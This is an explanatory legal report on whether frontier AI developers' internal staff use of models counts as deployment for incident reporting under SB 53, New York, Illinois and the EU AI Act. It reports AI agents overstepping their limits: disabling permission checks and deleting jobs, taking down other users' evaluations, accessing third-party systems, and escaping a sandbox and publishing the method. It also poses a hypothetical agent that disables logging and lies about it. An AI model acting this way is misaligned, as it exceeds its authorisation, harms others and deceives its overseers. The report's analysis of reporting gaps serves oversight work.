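# Whether Internal Employee Use of Frontier AI Models Counts as Deployment for Incident Reporting

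## What is internal use, and what depends on calling it deployment?

Internal use is the work that an AI developer's own staff, or the agents they run, do with a model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Staff at these companies usually work with a new model for weeks or months before its release. Engineers write code with it, and researchers run experiments. Some run it as an agent, which carries out a long task step by step using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser, sometimes with nobody watching.

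Accidents happen during that work, and several laws now require AI developers to report certain kinds of accident to a government. But much AI regulation descends from product law, under which a company takes on its duties when it puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this origin leaves gaps. A model that only staff use has not reached the market, even though it already does real work on real computers. Under some rules, whether that use counts as "deployment" determines whether the developer has to report an accident.

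Researchers mostly use the term "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available, for access or use, only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses the phrase to cover many arrangements and notes that some writers say "internal use" for the same thing. "Internal use" is the safer name, because "internal deployment" presupposes that such use counts as deployment, which is the point in dispute.

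Kwon and Casper use a slightly narrower definition. They require the system to be functioning and performing tasks, so a tool that engineers have built but not yet put into use is still in development. The difference matters for evaluation, a run meant to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. A researcher who opens a new model only to test it has access to it, which is enough to meet Stix and colleagues' definition, but it is doubtful that the model is "performing tasks" yet, as Kwon and Casper require.

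### The life of a frontier model

In principle, the stages follow a simple order. The developer trains the model on a large body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Along the way it saves snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given moment, and it may keep several versions side by side. One of these is often a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and complies with any request. Staff and outside testers then evaluate the snapshots to learn how well the model writes code, whether it could help someone build a weapon, and whether it deceives the people it works for. The developer then lets staff use the model, releases it to a few partners or early customers, and finally releases it to anyone who wants it.

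In practice the stages overlap. The best public record of this is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests. Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot of earlier models as soon as the checks made during training looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company added a 24-hour hold. A small group tried the model while it was kept out of the company's agentic tools, and specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen quick assessments. One replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic released the first version for internal use on 24 February 2026.

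Training continued, and over the following weeks Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, its term for staff use. It changed how it trained the model several times with those behaviours in mind. The company concedes that the 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only under monitoring when staff were already using the model for work. Outsiders learned of Mythos Preview on 7 April, when Anthropic announced a limited release to partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says the model had been available only internally for six weeks or more.

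Six weeks is not unusually long. Stix and colleagues note that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Some models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff were heavily using a system known only as Model 2, which the company then had no plans to release. A reporting rule that applies only after release would have started covering GPT-4 six months late and would not cover Model 2 unless Anthropic released it.

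Release can also happen piecemeal. In 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations, according to their system card. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Some customers had tried Fable 5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's announcement. Moving from internal to external use therefore involves several steps, and a law has to pick which one counts as deployment.

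### What staff can do that customers cannot

Coding is the main internal use of frontier models. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generates about 90% of the code written inside the company. Axios reports that Mythos 5 and Model 2 are also used for agentic work and generating data. Legal or personnel staff may use the models too. Pistillo describes a range of autonomy, from small, self-contained jobs to a future in which models run large parts of a developer's work on their own.

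Internal use already includes unattended agents. The blog rud.is (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's agents, and the company found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

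Customer access differs from internal use in several ways, most obviously because staff may have a better model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. The same commentary gives a much smaller lead on a general capability index, equal to about a month of ordinary progress, so the size of the gap depends on the measure. For a developer that uses models to build models, the research score is arguably the relevant measure.

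Safeguards also differ. Companies add filters to the models they sell and train them to refuse harmful requests. Inside the company, the users are known employees, and Kwon and Casper point out that developers often give their researchers helpful-only versions because these are more useful. An employee with the right permissions may also rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems.

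An internal agent can also have wider access than a customer's model. A customer's requests go through a metered and logged interface, while an internal agent may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. When Stix and colleagues described such permissions in April 2025, they called the exercise speculative because developers had published almost nothing about their internal arrangements. There is now firmer evidence, including an incident listed by Anthropic that no ordinary customer's chatbot could have caused. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, and the model took down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

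Safeguards do not depend only on whether the user is staff or an outsider, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 the company had sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or automatic checks around its most autonomous internal agents, and had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other agentic use by staff. The trusted partners who use Mythos 5 and the external evaluators who test models for hacking ability get versions with fewer safeguards than the public does. A rule based only on who the user is will therefore sometimes misjudge how well the model is safeguarded.

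### Three questions under one name

People who ask whether internal use "counts as deployment" may want to know any of the following:

1. Is internal use "deployment", as a given law or company policy defines that word?
2. Does the law cover internal use at all, under whatever name?
3. Must the developer report a particular event that occurs during internal use?

Whether a law counts internal use as deployment does not settle whether incidents during that use must be reported. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, which excludes staff use. But the law also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as Pistillo observes, and its duty to report critical safety incidents depends on a separate list of events. Under SB 53, a developer may therefore have to report an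 event before it has deployed the model. Conversely, a law could cover staff use in full but define reportable events by the injury or damage they cause. A developer could then have a serious near miss and no duty to report it.

Under other texts, regulation does depend entirely on release. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the US in September 2025. On their reading, regulators could enforce it only when a developer releases a system externally, so a model used only internally would face no enforcement, whatever its capabilities. That is an odd result for a bill that directs evaluators to look for "loss-of-control scenarios", since a developer can lose control of a model inside its own data centre.

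Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. A lawyer could argue for a broader reading that covers internal use, but a regulator might well choose the narrower one.

Pistillo also warns against confusing laws that cover internal use as such with laws that impose duties before release, such as assessing risks throughout a model's life, because they cover the model anyway. The distinction may make little practical difference for a model on its way to market, since the early duties apply either way. But if only release brings a model within the law, those duties never apply to a model that the developer intends to keep to itself.

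Risk reports are different from incident reports. Maheshwari and colleagues find that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (a similar state law) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to produce risk reports on internal use, which describe the safeguards in place and the dangers that remain. A developer files an incident report to notify an authority that something has gone wrong, usually within a deadline of hours or days. A developer could meet its risk reporting obligations and still not have to notify an authority when an agent disables its own monitoring.

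What counts as something going wrong also varies. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, offers widely useful definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Both definitions include development, so neither depends on whether anyone has deployed the system.

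### Four test cases

Reporting rules differ on whether harm must occur, whether a test counts, whether the victim must be an outsider, and whether the model must do anything. Four invented cases separate these questions.

- **Case 1.** An engineer's coding agent, running an unreleased model, switches off a logging check and then denies having done so. No outsider suffers any effect.
- **Case 2.** The model does the same thing, switching off a logging check and denying it, in a test that researchers built to provoke such conduct.
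- **Case 3.** During a capability test that nobody meant to provoke such conduct, the model enters another company's server.
- **Case 4.** An intruder copies the weights of a model that only staff use. Nobody is hurt.

Case 1 involves deception but no damage. Under the OECD's definitions, it is at most a hazard, and only if the missing logs could plausibly lead to harm. The conduct in Case 2 is identical, but the researchers were deliberately looking for it and had presumably arranged for it to do no damage. A rule based only on what the model did will treat the two cases alike.

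Case 3 has an outside victim even though the model has not been released and no employee was using it for work. It is also the most realistic of the four cases. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a third party's test environment open to the internet (Anthropic reviews them in its August post).

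In Case 4, someone steals the model's weights, and the model itself does nothing. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model, without any monitoring its developer had set up. The OECD's list of harms includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so the theft might count as an incident. But the definition also requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the harm, and the theft doesn't fit that wording well.

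A single real event can fall under more than one case. In a behavioural test described by Anthropic, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. The breakout belongs with Case 2, since the test called for it. The posting is closer to Case 3 because nobody had asked for it and its effects reached the open internet, even though it happened during a test.

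## Do SB 53 and similar state laws treat staff use as deployment?

California's SB 53 does not treat staff use as deployment, and New York and Illinois have since modelled their own laws on it. But most accidents during staff use stay out of the reports because three of the four kinds of reportable event require harm that has already happened, not because of how deployment is defined.

### What "deploy" means

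Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The law does not define "third party", but in ordinary usage a company's employees are not third parties.

The definition of deployment also excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can send a model to outside safety testers without deploying it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was probably a deployment, because the partners received the model for defensive cybersecurity work. A contractor's use of an unreleased model to do the company's bookkeeping is harder to classify, because the contractor is neither an employee nor someone developing the model. It is also unclear whether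 a sister company in the same corporate group is a third party, since the law defines "affiliate" but uses the word only to add up revenue.

SB 53 leaves very little room to read "deploy" as covering more than release, although Stix and colleagues thought most legal texts did leave such room. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and courts generally presume that each word in such a list adds something. If deployment already included staff use, "use" would add almost nothing. The law also requires large developers to explain how they review their safeguards when deciding "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", which presents deployment and extensive internal use as alternatives.

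A model can fall under SB 53 without being released. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. Neither definition mentions customers, so an in-house system such as Anthropic's Model 2 would qualify if its training used enough computing power.

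### Which duties wait for release

SB 53 imposes duties at different points, and only one of the main duties depends on deployment. Some apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Applies to a model that only staff use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No |
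| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Discovering an incident | Yes |

The transparency report is the document most outsiders see, usually as part of a system card. A company must publish it before or when it deploys the model. A model used only internally does not require a report, however heavily staff rely on it.

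SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, several of which directly concern staff use. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must then follow the approach it describes, but the law sets no standard for that approach.

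Developers send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally deals with disasters. Developers also have a good deal of control here. They must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify what tests an assessment should contain. They may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule if they tell Cal OES in writing.

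### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. **Requires death or injury.**
2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. **Requires harm, which may be to property alone.**
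3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. **Requires death or injury.**
4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the law spells out. **Requires no harm.**

The thresholds for catastrophic harm are very high. There must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property could therefore qualify even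 if it hurt nobody. The law excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in a company's share price would not count.

SB 53's reporting rules appear to cover critical safety incidents during staff use, even before a model is released. The operative clause covers any critical safety incident that involves one of the developer's frontier models, and it does not mention deployment. The official reporting form must also record whether the incident was associated with internal use, and the legislature would have had no reason to require that field if such incidents were never reportable. A developer could argue that staff use is excluded because the law's opening findings say incident reporting allows people to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, but this argument is weak given the operative clause and the form.

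### The deception clause, element by element

Deception is the only kind of incident that can occur without a victim, so most reporting questions about staff use depend on the wording of the deception provision. The provision is awkwardly drafted, since read literally it defines an incident as a type of model, but it sets five conditions that must all be met.

First, the model must use "deceptive techniques", which the law does not define. Giving an engineer a false answer, forging log entries, or disguising code to look harmless would presumably qualify. Under this wording, an agent that openly deletes a monitoring file would not meet the condition, because it has interfered with monitoring without deceiving anyone.

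The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", so deceiving customers does not count. Because an employee at work acts for the company, deceiving an engineer about the engineer's own project is most naturally read as deceiving the developer. This kind of deception is therefore most likely to occur during internal use, where staff instruct the model and check its work every day.

The model's purpose in deceiving must also be "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. Because the clause concerns purpose, a failed attempt may count, but purpose is hard to prove. An agent that reports that its tests passed when it never ran them has deceived the engineer, but it may only have been hiding poor work. Somebody has to infer from transcripts and logs whether it was also trying to get around a control, and the developer's own staff hold those records.

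The law then exempts conduct in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Safety researchers regularly build situations that tempt a model to deceive them, and without the exemption they might have to report a successful experiment as an incident. The exemption depends on the test's purpose, so it doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of biology knowledge or a hacking test like the one in Case 3. It also doesn't apply to the other kinds of incident. If a developer lost control of a model during a test of deception and someone died, the developer would have to report the death.

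The last condition is the hardest to apply. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law does not specify the baseline for that increase. It could be the risk posed by the previous model, the figure in the developer's latest assessment, or the level of risk the company believed existed just before the deception. Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, so the developer has to decide whether an episode as small as a disabled log is evidence about the chance of such a disaster.

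Two readings are plausible. The list of catastrophic conduct includes evading the developer's control, so on the broad reading, a model that does this on a small scale has shown that it might do so on a large one. The instruction that courts should construe the law "liberally" to serve its purposes supports this reading. On the narrow reading, a single lie about a log in a low-stakes task demonstrates nothing about mass casualties. The word "demonstrates" supports this reading, since it seems to require more than a hint. A cautious developer would report under either reading, but a developer that preferred not to report could defend that decision.

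### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule is less protective than it appears because it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and a theft of weights or a loss of control becomes one only after somebody has been hurt. If a developer learns that thieves have copied a model and plan to use it in an attack next week, SB 53 does not require a warning, because the theft has not yet injured anyone. Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that could trigger the 24-hour duty before any harm.

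According to the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

The public will learn little from these filings. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymised, aggregated annual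 report on the incidents it has reviewed, so readers might learn that incidents occurred but not which company's model was involved.

A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the threshold for "large", the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

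### How the bill lost its near misses

An earlier version of SB 53, from the summer of 2025, would have required reports of many more events than the final law does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it then stood. Unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable whether or not anyone was hurt, and loss of control was reportable if it damaged property. Deception was reportable if it was aimed at subverting controls and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The condition about catastrophic risk was added later.

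Wiener had also agreed to add a fifth kind of incident. A developer would have had to notify the attorney general, who at that stage was to receive the reports, the first time a model reached one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk, even if nothing had gone wrong. The requirement would also have covered unreleased models, since a developer may well discover a dangerous capability before release.

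By September most of this was gone. A second analysis by the committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and written for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Weight theft and loss of control now counted only if they resulted in death or injury. The bill no longer included the fifth kind of incident, and it had added the last condition on deception. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

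The September changes also reduced what the public would learn about internal use, while still requiring developers to report on it to the state. The July version of the bill required large developers to publish on their websites their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The September version instead required them to send confidential summaries to Cal OES, and it added a field to the incident form for identifying internal use. The definition of "deploy" focused on third parties throughout, so it did not contribute to the narrowing.

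The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected even to confidential reporting. They called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They also argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. Anthropic supported the bill, including the confidential reporting on internal use. The Assembly committee defended that reporting by saying that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", when no transparency report yet exists.

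The objection about leaks has some merit, because a summary of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But that risk is a reason to limit who sees the reports, not to exclude near misses from a confidential reporting system. The objection about deadlines is even weaker, since SB 53 lets a developer file an early report and amend it later. Neither objection justifies making a theft of weights reportable only when someone is injured.

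### Cases 1, 2 and 4 in California

In Case 1, a coding agent switches off a logging check and denies it to an engineer. Whether the model has been released doesn't matter. Nobody is hurt, so the event can be reportable only as deception. The denial is deceptive, the engineer represents the developer, and the agent was doing ordinary work outside any evaluation.

Two points remain open. The first is whether the agent used deception to subvert monitoring, since it disabled the check before it lied. The better reading is that it did, because the lie kept the check off, or at least hid the gap, and so continued the subversion, though a lawyer could argue otherwise on a literal reading. The second is whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which depends on the facts. If the log recorded an agent's activity on the cluster that stores the company's weights, and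 the agent had disabled it more than once, the case for reporting is strong. If the log belonged to a minor software test, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Case 1 is therefore possibly reportable, and the developer makes the first decision in private. Under the July draft, which lacked the catastrophic risk condition, it would very probably have been reportable.

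Case 2 involves the same conduct, but in a test that researchers built to provoke it. It is not reportable, because the exemption for evaluations directly covers it. The state may still learn of the result from the developer's risk assessments. If a large developer uses the test in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, it must send Cal OES a summary of that assessment. If it later deploys the model, it must also summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. Neither document has to describe the individual test.

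SB 53 does not require the developer in Case 4 to report the stolen weights, because weight theft is a reportable incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control, and the deception category does not apply because the model did nothing.

The theft also does not qualify as catastrophic harm, even though the weights of a leading model could well be worth more than $1 billion and the law's definition of property includes intangible property. The loss has to come from an incident in which the model does one of the listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and in Case 4 a human stole the weights. It is also unclear whether a company has lost property when it still holds the original. The answer would change if the model itself had broken out and copied its weights elsewhere with no human supervision, and the loss exceeded $1 billion.

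The theft could become reportable later if the thieves used the model to injure someone. The developer would then have 15 days from discovering the resulting incident to report it, but by that point a warning would have lost most of its value. The July draft required a report of the theft itself.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so that a theft of model weights counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, but it does not require the company to report anything. A protected employee may go to the attorney general only with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

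### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the version the legislature had passed that year and replaced it with a new article. Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the changes brought New York's law closer to California's but left some differences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of the two laws as largely identical.

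Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it is largely based on the California and New York laws, but it is the first US state AI law to require independent audits of developers' compliance. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force of the three.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
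|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reasonable grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
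| Reports go to | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Form identifies internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
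| Annual public-sector report on incidents begins | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The California, New York and Illinois laws barely differ in their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to the other two, so all three cover a developer's "use" of a model as well as its deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, repeats California's definition of "deploy" but also excludes giving a third party a model mainly for research. This moves the definition slightly further from internal use, because a developer can share a model with more outsiders without deploying it.

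New York and Illinois have some rules that expressly apply before release. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law as covering models developed, deployed or operating in the state. In Illinois, from January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The state can use the names, addresses and ownership details in the statement to identify who is building frontier models, but the statement contains no information about accidents.

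The deadline is the more important change. California allows 15 days from discovery, while the other two states give a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, sets out the New York rule in full. Under the 72-hour rule, a company can no longer wait for its internal investigation to reach a firm conclusion before reporting. For a developer subject to all three laws, 72 hours will in effect become the general deadline in January 2027, because it would make little sense to tell New York on the third day and California on the fifteenth.

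A shorter deadline does not make more events reportable. Illinois uses the same four kinds of incident as California, with the same harm requirements, so Case 1 is possibly reportable there too, and Cases 2 and 4 are not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's deception clause also requires materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the amended New York law closely follows California's, the results there are very likely the same.

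The Illinois audits will also examine staff use. Each year from 2028, an independent auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted material and must assess the developer's internal controls. The required audit does not cover the separate section on incident reporting, but the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor checking whether the developer followed that part of its framework could therefore ask how it decided that an event like Case 1 was not reportable.

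## Does the EU AI Act reach a model that only its developer uses?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, probably covers some but not all models that only the developer's staff use. No article sets a rule for such use, and Pistillo calls the Act's coverage an open question. SB 53 mainly limits reporting through its harm requirement, but in the EU a developer must first determine whether the Act applies to the model.

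### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains on its AI Act Service Desk that an AI agent will typically be a system that contains a general-purpose model. An engineer using an internal coding agent is therefore usually using both.

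Systems and models come under the Act in different ways. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. The definitions are as follows:

- **Placing on the market** (Articles 3(9) and 3(10)) means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
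- **Putting into service** (Article 3(11)) means "the supply of an AI system for first use", either to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

"Own use" describes well what staff do with an internal agent, but the phrase appears only in the Act's definition for AI systems, and the incident duty that matters most to frontier developers applies to models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents. AI systems have separate incident rules, but these cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, not ordinary coding.

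### The internal-process test

Recital 97 comes closest to addressing staff use directly. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but are not rules themselves. One sentence of Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. The next says that the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

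The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state the converse of this exception. They give examples of placing a model on the market that include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Service Desk repeats the test and says that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least" in these situations. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

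The guidelines do not define "essential". If a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to maintain the chatbot it sells in Europe, and AI writes most of the company's code, the model is arguably essential to the product. The developer could reply that customers receive answers from a different, released model, and that its engineers could immediately go back to an older coding tool. The Commission's argument is stronger for work that keeps a live product running than for research on a product that does not exist yet.

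The test may also depend on where the customers are rather than where the staff work, because the Service Desk refers to third parties on the EU market. On that reading, a team in San Francisco could place a model on the EU market by using it for work essential to a service sold in France.

These tests can produce odd results. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would easily meet the test about people's rights. If it used the same model only to design a successor, it might meet neither test. Yet Pistillo notes that the EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

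### Pistillo's four routes into the Act

Pistillo's memorandum offers four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal use within the Act. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the memorandum, concedes in its summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), that internal models and systems are "not obviously within the scope".

The most direct argument that the Act applies rests on Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers "putting into service" AI systems. That term includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union for its "intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use it to mean making something available. On this reading, a developer that gives its European staff an internal agent has supplied a system for its own use. It can also meet the "intended purpose" requirement, because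 the provider chooses the purpose and may choose an internal one. The argument applies to both European and foreign developers, provided the use is "in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of staff in a company's EU offices, but says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

This route brings in the agent, but the duty to report serious incidents applies to the model inside it. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, arguing that the model counts as placed on the market because the developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper read the recital the same way. But its exception for purely internal processes applies "in any case", which suggests that the exception overrides the sentence about integration. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote without reconciling it with that sentence. If the exception prevails, integration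 brings in only internal uses that are essential to a product or affect people's rights, and the Commission's guidelines already cover those.

A developer could also argue that no recital can extend the Act to models that Article 2 leaves out. Pistillo relies on a similar principle elsewhere in the memorandum, citing EU case law under which a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo answers that leaving out internal models would distort the Act, which would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, though Pistillo acknowledges that legislators may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models.

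Another route is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation expressly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On this reading, a developer could place a model on the market by making it available to European staff for company work, even if nobody outside the company receives it. This is the only one of the four routes that would cover a model without relying on the system around it.

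However, this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "market", as Pistillo accepts. It would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act defines separately. Pistillo cites the Commission's guidelines in support, but quotes only the words about internal processes and omits the condition that these processes must be essential or affect people's rights. With that condition included, the guidelines support a narrower version of the argument.

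Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers established or located in the EU, and the Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". An American developer could therefore come within the Act if its employees in Paris use an agent built in California. Staff use is a form of deployment under the plain meaning of this definition, which is the opposite of the position under SB 53. But this does little for incident reporting. The Service Desk points out that the rules on general-purpose models regulate only the provider, so being a deployer does not create a duty to report under Article 55.

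The last route, Article 2(1)(c), has the widest geographical reach because it covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their AI system's output is used in the EU. Pistillo imagines a foreign developer that automates some of its research abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU, who then use them. Since output includes content, recommendations and decisions, a single research memo might be enough for the Act to apply.

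A court may hesitate to read the Act this broadly, because it would then apply to a Californian system whenever somebody in Europe uses code the system wrote. Under the Act's definitions, a company becomes the provider of a system by placing it on the market or putting it into service, and putting it into service for its own use requires use "in the Union". A developer that runs its agent only in California may therefore be a deployer under this route but not a provider. Like the route through "deployer", this one covers systems and does not by itself create a duty to report incidents involving the model.

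### Does daily coding fall under the research exclusions?

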